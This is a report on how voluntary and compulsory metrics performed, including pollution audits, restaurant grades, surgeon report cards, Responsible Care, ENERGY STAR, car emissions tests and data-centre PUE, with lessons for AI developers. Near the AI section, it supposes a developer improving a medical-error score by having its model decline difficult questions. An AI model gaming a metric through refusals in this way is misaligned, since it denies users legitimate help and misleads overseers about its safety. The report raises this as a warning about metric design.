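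Reported concentrations of PM10, airborne particles up to ten micrometres across, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were correct, the earlier figures had left out about a quarter of the pollution. A new instrument might also read higher than an old one without anyone having falsified the data. But in a working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues reported that the jump was larger in poorer cities, and also in cities with dirtier air, where officials presumably had more to gain from underreporting. A difference between instruments wouldn't obviously explain that pattern.

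After automation corrected the figures, online searches for face masks and air filters, which are a good predictor of purchases, also went up. So the earlier figures had probably led people to protect themselves less than they would have with accurate figures. The theory in the last section left out this harm to the public, since it assumed that the waste fell on the company that gamed the score.

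The Chinese study is strong evidence about reporting, but it doesn't show that automation made the air cleaner. The Gujarat trial also measured the effect on emissions, but with a much smaller sample and a more elaborate intervention. Automatic measurement still leaves some choices to people, such as where to put the monitor and who maintains it.

### Grades in restaurant windows

Both of those studies concern whether a reported number is true, but a metric can also work by giving customers a true number they didn't have before. In the best-known case, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores then rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. They also found evidence that health improved partly because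 restaurants became cleaner, and not only because customers switched to cleaner ones.

To estimate the effect on health, Jin and Leslie used hospital admissions from 1995 to 1999. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-related illnesses with other digestive disorders that grading shouldn't affect. Each of the county's 88 cities had to decide separately whether to make posting compulsory, and until a city did, its restaurants could choose whether to show their grade. Jin and Leslie could therefore study compulsory and voluntary posting separately, and they estimated that each reduced admissions for food-related illnesses by roughly 20%.

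This looked like very good news for voluntary metrics, because it suggested that restaurants with a standard card to display would improve even if they weren't required to display it. The result also influenced policy. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grading, and that officials or commentators cited the health finding in 61% of the adoption debates identified in the study.

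Ho and colleagues were planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and King County when they calculated that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect there, because food-poisoning admissions vary so much from year to year. They wondered why an effect had been easy to detect in Los Angeles, so they extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added official records of reported illnesses. They reproduced the original result using the original five years of data. But the longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began. Admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and were already falling by the time the grade cards appeared.

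They then ran a placebo test by applying the original method to other southern Californian counties, none of which had changed its grading policy. A sound method should show no effect there, but the original method showed almost the same effect as in Los Angeles.

They also found a flaw in the statistical model, which a simplified case illustrates. Suppose food-related admissions fall by 20% in both Los Angeles and the neighbouring counties as the outbreak fades, while other digestive admissions don't change in either place. Grading has then done nothing. The correct calculation takes the food-related change minus the other digestive change in each place, and subtracts one result from the other:

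(−20 − 0) − (−20 − 0) = 0

The original model allowed the two kinds of illness to have different trends in Los Angeles but only a single shared trend elsewhere. In this example, it would omit the second bracket and attribute the full 20% to grading. When Ho and colleagues corrected the model and used southern California as the comparison, the effect disappeared. With the rest of the state as the comparison, it disappeared once they used the corrected model and also counted campylobacter, a leading cause of food poisoning missing from the original list of illnesses.

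In a reply in the same journal, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. But they acknowledged that the fall was pronounced only against the centre and north of the state, and was statistically insignificant against the rest of the south. Grading could have had some effect outside the county, for example if restaurant chains raised their standards across the region. But salmonella cases in the south had started to fall before 1995, which a 1998 policy can't explain, so the outbreak seems the better explanation for most of the decline.

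This doesn't prove that the grades did nothing for health. In a working-paper version, Ho and colleagues noted that a few outbreaks cause the vast majority of food-poisoning admissions, and that the better designs lack the statistical power to detect even fairly large effects. The comparison of compulsory and voluntary posting is even weaker. Most of the county's larger cities made posting compulsory during 1998, so the estimates for voluntary and compulsory posting come mainly from 1998 and 1999, respectively. If the fading outbreak produced the overall decline, it could have produced both estimates.

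Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the other two findings, on inspection scores and customers, but later work supports the one about customers. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received a warning were less likely to get a second one.

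A rise in inspection scores is harder to interpret, because kitchens may have become cleaner or inspectors more lenient. The website Transparency Policy mentions some evidence that inspectors did become more lenient over time. Ho, in *Fudging the nudge*, found that San Diego's grades were inflated across the board and that New York's inspectors scored inconsistently. Hospital admissions were valuable in the Los Angeles study because they didn't depend on inspectors' scoring, so without that result, the improvement in scores has no independent check.

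*Incomplete Disclosure*, which examined a voluntary restaurant grading system, found that the better A-grade restaurants tended not to post their grades, while weaker A-grade and stronger B-grade restaurants posted theirs. This contradicts the unravelling argument, which predicts that the best restaurants will post first. The best restaurants apparently felt they had nothing to prove. If well-regarded AI companies behaved similarly, a steward couldn't assume that a company that didn't publish its result had done poorly.

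### Surgeons and the patients they turn away

Hospitals can change their scores by changing whom they treat. In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around a blocked artery. It added individual surgeons' rates in 1992, and Pennsylvania published figures for both hospitals and surgeons late that year. The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, so that a hospital wouldn't look worse for treating sicker patients.

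Early studies of New York's surgeon report cards found that deaths after bypass surgery fell sharply. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, suspected that surgeons had partly achieved this by choosing healthier patients. Surgeons know things about their patients that databases don't record, so they can turn away people whose risk is higher than the adjusted figures allow for. Even with a fair adjustment, a surgeon with few cases may worry that one or two unlucky deaths will ruin their published score. In one survey that the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients.

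Dranove and colleagues studied elderly patients who arrived at hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they later had a bypass. Studying only bypass patients can't settle the matter, because surgeons choose whom to operate on. Hospitals have little control over who arrives with a heart attack, because it is an emergency. The researchers used records of nearly 1.8 million such patients from 1987 to 1994, from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, and compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

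The study used hospital spending on each patient in the year before admission to measure how ill patients already were. Between 1990 and 1994, this spending fell by 7% for bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania, the two report-card states, and was flat for bypass patients elsewhere. For heart-attack patients, it rose by 8% to 9% in both groups of states. So the population at risk was changing in much the same way everywhere, but surgeons in the report-card states were operating on healthier people. They also operated more often. A heart-attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a national average of about 13%, and the whole increase was among less seriously ill patients.

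The researchers then estimated the report cards' effect on health in two ways, first for bypass patients alone, as in the earlier studies, and then for everyone who had a heart attack:

| Outcome within a year | Change among bypass patients (percentage points) | Change among all heart-attack patients (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Death | −1.17 | +0.45 (could be chance) |
| Return to hospital with heart failure | +0.14 (could be chance) | +0.50 |
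| Return to hospital with another heart attack | −0.10 (borderline) | +0.02 (could be chance) |

There was no sign that the report cards reduced deaths among heart-attack patients as a whole, and more of these patients came back with heart failure. The policy appeared to save lives because its reporting boundary included only patients who had surgery.

The harm fell mainly on sicker patients, those who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points. The average rate for all patients was 9.4%. Sicker patients also had more repeat heart attacks and received fewer angioplasties, which open a blocked artery without bypass surgery. Healthier patients benefited slightly. Hospital spending rose for both groups, but the increase was not statistically significant when the researchers compared the two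 states only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. The increase in heart failure among sicker patients persisted in that comparison.

The report cards also had one benefit their supporters had hoped for, as seriously ill heart-attack patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals. The researchers used teaching status as a rough sign of quality. Publication therefore improved the matching of patients to hospitals but also encouraged surgeons to turn some patients away, and over this period the harm outweighed the benefit. Healthcare Economist's blog post *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) compares the paper with newer work by Chen and Meinecke. According to the post, both papers found quality improvements and patient selection when report cards were public, and the incentive for either was weaker when they were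 not.

Dranove and colleagues cautioned that they had at most four years of data after publication began, and that in the longer run weak surgeons might stop doing bypasses while others invested in their skills. They suggested changing the metric instead of dropping it. If a state reported results for everyone with a given illness, a hospital couldn't improve its score by refusing to operate.

### What carries over to AI developers

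Most of these schemes were compulsory. A Gujarat plant that filed no audit risked losing its water and electricity, and New York and Pennsylvania required publication. Even so, about 30% of the Gujarat plants filed no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were less likely to file. An AI developer with a poor result risks much less by leaving a voluntary programme. The only estimate here of how voluntary posting affects outcomes comes from Los Angeles, and it is probably an artefact of the salmonella outbreak.

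The Gujarat plants cut their pollution partly because a regulator was ready to punish them. If AI developers adopted the same auditing arrangements but no regulator or large customer acted on the results, the reports might become more accurate without changing how the developers work. Accurate reports would still be useful, because regulators and customers need them to know when to act, but the trial gives little reason to expect that the reports alone would change practice.

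These studies could identify causal effects because they had many similar units to compare. There are only a few frontier developers, so a trial that assigned half of them to a new auditing system would provide very little evidence. However, a steward could randomise which test results are checked. If developers report hundreds of results a year, it could have a random fifth of them remeasured, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and estimate how often the reports are wrong.

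Repeating a safety test may be easier than remeasuring a chimney's emissions. Emissions vary from day to day, but a developer can keep a model unchanged and let a second party run the same test with the same harness, the software that sets the model's tools and number of attempts. The second party would need some assurance that it had been given the right version. Training compute is harder to remeasure, because the run is over by the time anyone reports it and an auditor has only the records. Automatic metering by someone other than the developer, such as a cloud provider, would be closer to the Chinese solution.

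The largest difference between these cases and AI is in how well outcomes can be measured. Researchers could measure a plant's waste water or count patients returning to hospital without relying on the score in question. Electricity meters could provide a similar independent measure of AI energy use. For safety, an independent lab can check that a model refuses 95% of a set of harmful requests, but there is no equivalent of the Medicare records to show how much harm the model later caused or prevented.

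If a metric reports the share of a model's medical answers that contain a dangerous mistake, the developer can improve the figure by having the model decline difficult questions, much as surgeons in the hospital study declined difficult patients. Counting every medical question users asked, and treating unhelpful refusals as failures, would remove most of that advantage.

AI companies could also pay for audits from a common fund and have someone else assign the auditors. This wouldn't require an agreed measure of safety, but developers would have to give up choosing their own auditors. In Gujarat, the regulator made the plants do so.

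## Voluntary industry programmes and product energy labels over time

In Gujarat, the researchers decided by lottery which plants got the new auditors, but companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, which makes its effect hard to measure. Suppose members of a pollution programme cut their emissions by 5% a year while other firms cut theirs by 3%. The programme may have helped, or it may have attracted firms that had already ordered cleaner equipment. Even if members did worse than other firms, the programme could still have helped them, because it may have attracted firms with old plants that were harder to clean up.

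Some of the best evidence on voluntary programmes comes from the chemical industry. Since 1987, all but the smallest American plants have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not they belong to a programme, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. The data are far from perfect because plants report their own releases, but researchers can use them to compare members and non-members on a measure that no trade association controls.

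### Responsible Care and the firms that joined it

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in October 1989. During the 1980s, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's own polls found that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so one company's accidents also hurt companies that were careful.

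Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes didn't say how much pollution to cut. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could have met the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

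King and Lenox used the toxic-release reports of 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business. They scored each plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction, then averaged the scores for each firm.

Large, well-known firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and so were firms that polluted more than others in their line of business. The higher membership among dirtier firms fits the theory of adverse selection. King and Lenox also offer more innocent explanations, that dirtier firms had more to learn from other members and that members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

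Members also improved more slowly. After the programme began, the average non-member's yearly rate of emission cuts rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for the average member. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the study period, so someone who looked only at that total could easily have judged Responsible Care a great success. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

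Slower improvement among members doesn't necessarily mean that the programme failed. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to non-members, putting them under more pressure to clean up. If so, the programme did some good, but any resulting improvement among non-members would make it look less effective when the two groups are compared.

King and Lenox also compared each firm's record as a member with its record as a non-member, to allow for permanent differences between firms. Members' relative performance still improved more slowly, but the difference could have been due to chance. The comparison relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that membership didn't speed up improvement, but weak evidence that it slowed it down.

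### Correcting for who joins

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used instrumental variables to address the selection problem. An instrument is something that makes a firm more likely to join but has no other effect on pollution at the plant under study. In an earlier working paper, they give the example of Dow Chemical. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has already done some of what the programme requires. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also belongs to a member firm, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. The researchers can then test whether pollution falls at plants like the one in Louisiana.

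Another instrument is whether the firm belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. Some firms had joined for the lobbying and came under the environmental programme a few years later.

The published study covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel nearly four years of progress. Pollution per unit of activity rose by a similar amount, 15.1%, so faster growth alone doesn't explain the increase.

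The method depends on assumptions that are hard to check. If Dow applied what it learned in New Jersey to its Louisiana plant, the instrument would affect pollution directly. In the working paper, which used a smaller sample, the average effect on pollution intensity was too small to distinguish from zero, with a likely range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The size of the increase is uncertain, but neither version found that Responsible Care reduced pollution.

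*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same researchers, found a better result for accidents. It estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by roughly two-thirds. One possible explanation, in terms of the multitask model, is that companies had stronger reasons of their own to work on safety, because an explosion destroys their equipment and injures their staff, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Companies may therefore have welcomed advice on preventing explosions and ignored advice on emissions.

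### Outside certification of Responsible Care

The American Chemistry Council announced a major reform in 2002. From 2005, members had to hire accredited auditors to certify their management systems, and all had to complete a first round by the end of 2007. The reform seems to address the main criticism of the original programme, but it had little measurable effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant average effect on accidents.

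The auditors in Gujarat probably made more difference because they measured emissions, and a regulator could act on the readings. Responsible Care auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, preliminary draft) notes that the certificate required a process but set no level of performance, which meant that a plant could pass honestly and still pollute as much as before.

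Government rules had also expanded, covering 75% of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, according to the same draft. Certification could add little where the law already required the same thing.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up to police themselves. The institute had twice given the federal nuclear regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. A trade body can do this only if a regulator can act on its reports. AI companies can already get a certificate much like Responsible Care's, because outside auditors certify them against ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI. Judging by Responsible Care, such a certificate may show that a developer has a process for managing risk without showing that its models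 are safer.

### Programmes with better results

Unlike Responsible Care, the EPA's 33/50 programme had numerical targets. In 1991, the agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. It offered technical help and public recognition, and didn't penalise companies that stayed out. Companies as a whole reached the second target a year early. However, the EPA measured the cuts from 1988, three years before the programme started, so its headline figure included reductions the programme couldn't have caused.

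In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) accounted for self-selection among chemical firms and estimated that taking part reduced releases by about 28% between 1991 and 1993. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), however, attributed only a very small share of participants' reductions to the programme.

The disagreement is partly about what participants would have done anyway. A plant might have been cutting its releases by 10% a year before 1991 and carried on at the same rate. The programme appears to work well if researchers compare that plant with plants that were never cutting, but has zero effect if they compare it with its own earlier trend. The results also depend on which chemicals are counted. Two of the 17 damage the ozone layer, and American law was already phasing them out. When Gamper-Rabindran excluded those two in a 2006 study of the same programme, much of its apparent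 success disappeared.

Participants in 33/50 also had little to gain or lose. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) contrast such programmes with ones that reward companies for joining or threaten those that don't. In Mexico's Clean Industry Program, a certified plant can in effect delay inspections and possible fines. Regulators in Japan and Europe can threaten stricter rules if companies don't volunteer.

The most encouraging results concern ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. A site sets its own environmental goals, and an outside auditor certifies that it has a working system for pursuing them. Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certified American facilities reduced their emissions more than comparable uncertified ones. Vidovic and colleagues report that Toffel (2006) reached the same conclusion by a different method, while King and others (2005) found no link between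 certification and lower emissions. Potoski and Prakash concluded that outside audits can help even if nobody publishes the results.

This is puzzling, because the chemical industry modelled its certification on ISO 14001. The most likely explanation is that different kinds of sites got certified. A site that applies for ISO 14001 voluntarily may have managers who already intend to cut pollution, or a large customer that wants them to. Responsible Care members had to get certified or leave their trade association, so willing and reluctant members went through the same process. If so, part of ISO 14001's measured success comes from the kind of site that applies. Potoski and Prakash did correct for self-selection, but such corrections can miss factors that are hard to observe, such as managers' intentions.

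### How ENERGY STAR sets its threshold

Product labels avoid some of these difficulties, because a fridge's electricity use is much easier to measure than a company's environmental conduct. The EPA started the voluntary ENERGY STAR label in 1992, and it covers more than 60 product categories. Almost 90% of Americans recognise the logo, according to KIOS's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* (2026).

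For large appliances, the EPA usually builds the ENERGY STAR label on two compulsory schemes. Federal minimum standards limit how much electricity a model may use, and the EnergyGuide label shows buyers what the model will cost to run. Manufacturers have to test their models for both, so for many years applying for ENERGY STAR required no extra tests. A company sent in a list of products that qualified.

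According to *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022), a full-size fridge had to use 10% less electricity than the federal limit to earn the Energy Star label before 2004. The EPA raised this to 15% in January 2004 and to 20% in April 2008. If the federal limit for a particular type of fridge was 500 kilowatt-hours a year, the most it could use and still qualify would have been 450, then 425, then 400. The EPA usually announces a change exactly a year ahead, so it can revise the metric quickly, even though companies lose the label on models that fail the new test.

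The federal limit, and therefore the label's threshold, depends on a fridge's size, where its freezer is and whether it makes ice. A large model with a limit of 700 kilowatt-hours gets the label if it uses 560, while a small model with a limit of 400 doesn't get it if it uses 390, although it uses far less electricity. Buyers can therefore use the label to find a large fridge that is efficient for its size, but not to learn that a smaller one would use less electricity.

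### What the label does to buyers and products

Houde found that fridge buyers fall into three groups. One compares running costs and ignores the ENERGY STAR label, another relies on the star and ignores running costs, and a large third group ignores both. Buyers who rely on the star will pay much more for it than they can expect to save on electricity. In theory, the star adds nothing to the EnergyGuide label, which already gives more detailed information. Houde concluded in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (2018) that the star makes some buyers think about energy but may discourage others from working through better information. A 2014 working paper by Houde estimated the cost of buyers' imperfect information at $12 to $17 per fridge sold.

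Houde estimates that manufacturers and shops charge 1% to 6% more for a fridge with the label, which closely matches the $16 to $75 that buyers are willing to pay for it.

He also found the bunching that the theory predicts. Using records of the models on sale from 2003 to 2011, he calculated how much less electricity each one used than its federal limit allowed. Most models clustered at one of two levels, just meeting either the federal limit or the ENERGY STAR requirement. When the requirement rose, the second cluster moved with it. Manufacturers introduced models that met the new requirement in the year the EPA announced it, and stopped selling the old ones after it took effect. Between revisions, more models moved up from the federal limit to the ENERGY STAR level.

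This is good evidence that a label can change products as well as reports about them, since companies redesigned their fridges. But manufacturers supplied the consumption figures, and in Gujarat a similar cluster of readings below the pollution limit turned out to be mostly invented.

The threshold also seems to discourage the best products. Houde found few models well above the requirement, except when a new requirement was on the way. Houde also warns, in *The Incidence of Coarse Certification*, that a pass-or-fail label may crowd out high quality. Manufacturers might also withhold an efficient design so that the EPA doesn't learn how far it could raise the requirement.

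Houde calls ENERGY STAR widely successful as marketing but ambiguous in its economic effects. The EPA estimates that the programme has saved Americans more than $500 billion in energy costs. That figure depends on what people would have bought without the label, and Responsible Care is hard to evaluate for the same reason, since we don't know what would have happened without it. Lee Zeldin, who heads the EPA, told Congress in 2025 that he expected ENERGY STAR was taking credit for much more than it should, but KIOS reported that the agency still had the savings claim on its website in early 2026.

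### Fake products and third-party testing

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, secretly tested the Energy Star label's controls. It invented four companies and applied for certification of 20 products that didn't exist. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reported that the programme certified 15 of them, rejected two and never replied about the other three. One certified product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Another was an "air purifier" that ABC News' *Government investigation faults Energy Star rating* described as a space heater with a feather duster glued on top.

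The programme had required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. It checked almost none of the manufacturers' claims about energy savings, although federal agencies had to buy certain certified products and about $300 million of public money was going into state rebates for efficient appliances. Two of the fake companies received purchase requests from real businesses that had found them on the list of ENERGY STAR partners.

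Officials from the EPA and the Department of Energy agreed that the label relied on self-certification, but said that tests of products already on sale and complaints from rivals kept products up to standard. GAO didn't test that claim. Its experiment shows that a dishonest company could easily have got the label, but it didn't measure how many labelled fridges fell short. ABC News noted that LG and Kenmore had recently been caught selling fridges that wrongly carried the label. A competitor can buy an LG fridge and measure it, which may explain why a programme with such weak entry controls kept its reputation for 18 years.

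After the investigation, the EPA moved towards independent testing and certification. Houde describes a mixed system in which some manufacturers have to use a third party and others can still send in a list. Manufacturers objected to the cost, and the government and industry have argued since about who should pay. The first Trump administration proposed funding the whole programme from a licence fee. Houde simulated such a fee and found that consumers would bear almost all of it through higher prices, with little effect on manufacturers' profits. The fee could easily cover the programme's costs but would leave society slightly worse off than public funding would, because fewer people would buy the efficient models.

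### A change of steward in 2026

A government-run label can lose political support. In 2025, the EPA drafted plans to eliminate ENERGY STAR, and President Trump's proposed budget included no funding for it. More than 1,000 manufacturers, home builders, local governments and campaign groups signed a letter asking the administration to keep it. Early in 2026, Congress gave the programme just over $33 million, slightly more than in 2024, and Trump signed the bill. But the EPA had lost staff by then, and an official at the U.S. Green Building Council told KIOS that certification of new products had slowed.

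On 3 March 2026, the EPA and the Department of Energy signed a ten-year agreement making the department the lead agency for Energy Star. Mondaq's *DOE's Energy Star Takeover And Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift* observes that the move has some logic, because the department already wrote the test procedures, but that the agreement doesn't say what will happen to the money Congress gave the EPA. Building owners also depend on the programme's Portfolio Manager tool to compare their energy use. According to BOMA (2026), their trade association, more than 330,000 buildings use it, covering nearly a quarter of American commercial floor space. BOMA noticed that the agreement covered trademarks, computer systems and databases but not staff, and asked the agencies to let experienced employees move with the programme. *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* (Freedman, 2026)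 reports that the agencies were finalising their transition plan in early September.

A larger change may come from the compulsory rules on which the label is based. The Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) announced a proposal in June to end home appliance and equipment mandates permanently. If the final rule abolishes the minimum standards for fridges, "20% better than the federal limit" will have no meaning, and the department will have to choose another baseline. Manufacturers would also have one less legal reason to test every model. ENERGY STAR cost little largely because it used a measurement that the law already required. A voluntary metric for AI compute has no such measurement to use, so its steward would have to pay for one or persuade developers to do so.

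### Europe's carmakers and the fuel-economy gap

Europe tried a voluntary target for car emissions first and a compulsory one later. In 1998, the European carmakers' association promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, about 25% below the 1995 level. The European Commission had said it would propose a law if the industry failed. The average in 2008 was about 154 grams. By then the Commission had given up on the voluntary approach, and in 2009 the EU adopted a binding target of 130 grams for 2015, with fines for carmakers that missed it.

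Carmakers met the binding target early, as measured by laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared official figures with fuel records from ordinary drivers in its *From Laboratory to Road* series. Cars used about 8% more fuel on the road than in the official test in 2001, and about 39% more in 2017. Between those years, the official average fell from roughly 170 grams of CO2 per kilometre to 119, a cut of 30%. Adjusted for the gap, average emissions fell from about 184 grams to 165, a cut of only 10%.

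Compulsory schemes can be gamed too. The official test was compulsory throughout for every model sold in Europe, and government-approved bodies oversaw the results. But the rules let carmakers prepare the car and choose favourable conditions, and they did so more as the official figure became more valuable to them. Most of the gap opened up after the EU had decided on binding targets, when many countries were also basing car taxes on the official figure.

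*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) used fuel data from Dutch drivers to document the growing gap between rated and actual fuel consumption, and examined who gained and lost from it. Misleading ratings harm buyers, who may choose the wrong car and spend more on fuel than they expected. But gaming costs carmakers less than re-engineering an engine, and competition leads them to pass some of the saving on through lower prices. In most of the paper's simulations, buyers gained overall even when the ratings misled them, while the losses fell on everyone affected by the extra emissions. This may help explain why customers don't always punish gaming. The same could happen with AI if cheaper compliance lowered the price of a model whose risks fall mainly on other people.

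After the EU began introducing a more realistic test in 2017, the gap between official and real-world figures shrank, then began to grow again. Using German data, the ICCT estimated it at about 8% for cars registered in 2018 and 14% for those registered in 2022. New cars must now also carry a device that records fuel use, which lets regulators check laboratory results against actual driving. The Commission published its first results in 2024, showing that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more than their official figures.

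For plug-in hybrids, real emissions were about three and a half times the official figure. Much of the difference came from the test's formula, which assumed owners would charge the battery and drive on electricity far more often than they did. A carmaker could follow the procedure exactly and still publish a very misleading figure. The EU has begun to correct the assumption using data from the devices.

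## Power usage effectiveness, the data-centre industry's own metric

European officials oversaw the test that carmakers learned to beat, but data-centre companies wrote their own efficiency metric and used it for years before most governments took an interest. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is probably the closest precedent for an AI compute metric. It applies to the kind of building where developers train and run their models, and much of the industry adopted it without a law. The formula is simple:

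PUE = total energy used by the data centre ÷ energy used by its IT equipment

IT equipment means servers, storage and networking gear. Everything else is overhead, mainly cooling and the electricity lost in transformers and backup batteries. A data centre with a PUE of 2.0 uses as much energy on overhead as on computing, and one with a PUE of 1.0 would have no overhead. The ratio doesn't depend on how much useful work the servers do.

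### From a vendors' club to an international standard

Christian Belady and Christopher Malone proposed the PUE ratio in 2006. The Green Grid, a consortium whose early members included Intel, AMD, Dell, IBM and Microsoft, adopted it in 2007. The consortium's adoption made PUE vendor-neutral in the weak sense, although the members sold products to data centres.

The consortium discussed PUE with experts at a 2007 meeting in Santa Clara, California. Uptime Institute's *PUE* (2020), written by a company that advises and certifies data centres, reports that the clearest message was that the industry shouldn't use PUE to compare sites. Two identical buildings in Helsinki and Seville would get different figures because of the weather. A bank that duplicates its power equipment to keep its servers running through any single failure loses more electricity in that equipment than a company that can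 tolerate an outage.

The Uptime Institute wrote that, thirteen years later, the industry was doing almost exactly what the experts had warned against. Google began publishing its figures in 2008, and companies came to routinely advertise a low PUE when announcing new data centres. Planners then made it a condition for building. New data centres in the Netherlands must have a PUE of 1.2 or less, according to IO+'s *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (2026). Germany and China also have minimum performance standards for new sites, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings And Consults On Minimum* (2026).

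This was probably unavoidable. Engineers wanted a number for tracking their own building from year to year, but a customer choosing between two suppliers needs numbers that can be compared. Once operators published the figures, The Green Grid could not stop people from ranking them. The steward of an AI compute metric could attach the same warning, but people would probably rank the figures anyway.

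Operators also calculated PUE in different ways. On 13 January 2010, representatives of The Green Grid, the Uptime Institute, several other industry groups, the US Department of Energy and the EPA's ENERGY STAR programme met to agree on common rules. They made PUE their preferred metric and set a minimum standard for where to measure IT energy. A task force from these bodies worked out the details in *Recommendations for Measuring and Reporting Overall Data Center Efficiency* (2011), which repeated the warning that anyone comparing sites should first check whether climate or reliability explained the difference.

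In the agreement, government agencies endorsed an industry metric without making it compulsory. In 2016 the ISO and IEC published an international standard for PUE, ISO/IEC 30134-2. PUE no longer depended on the Green Grid by 2019, when the group became part of a larger trade association.

### When PUE and electricity use move in opposite directions

An operator can lower PUE while using more electricity, without breaking any rule. Suppose a site uses 1,000 kW for IT and 300 kW for overhead. To save on cooling, the operator lets the air get warmer. Cooling power drops by 40 kW, but the fans inside the servers speed up and draw another 50 kW, which counts as IT energy.

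Alternatively, the operator removes servers that are switched on but idle. IT power drops by 200 kW, but overhead drops by only 30 kW because the lights, pumps and transformers still have to run.

| Case | IT (kW) | Overhead (kW) | Total (kW) | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 300 | 1,300 | 1.30 |
| Warmer air | 1,050 | 260 | 1,310 | 1.25 |
| Idle servers removed | 800 | 270 | 1,070 | 1.34 |

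Warmer air improves PUE but uses an extra 88,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Removing the idle servers cuts total use by 18%, or about 2 million kilowatt-hours a year, but makes PUE worse. A manager whose bonus depended on PUE would have a reason to run the air warmer and keep the idle servers.

Up to a point, running a data centre warmer saves more energy on cooling than the extra energy the server fans use, and it has been one of the industry's main sources of savings. But an operator that watches only PUE can't tell when it has passed that point.

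In 2013 a group of engineers led by Michael Patterson proposed a partial fix, total-power usage effectiveness (TUE), which moves the servers' fans and power supplies out of the IT figure and into overhead. If these use 100 of the original 1,000 kW, TUE starts at 1,300 ÷ 900, or 1.44, and rises to 1.46 with the warmer air, so it moves in the right direction. However, measuring TUE requires meters inside the servers, and it still gets worse when the operator removes idle servers, because it counts the electricity their chips draw as useful.

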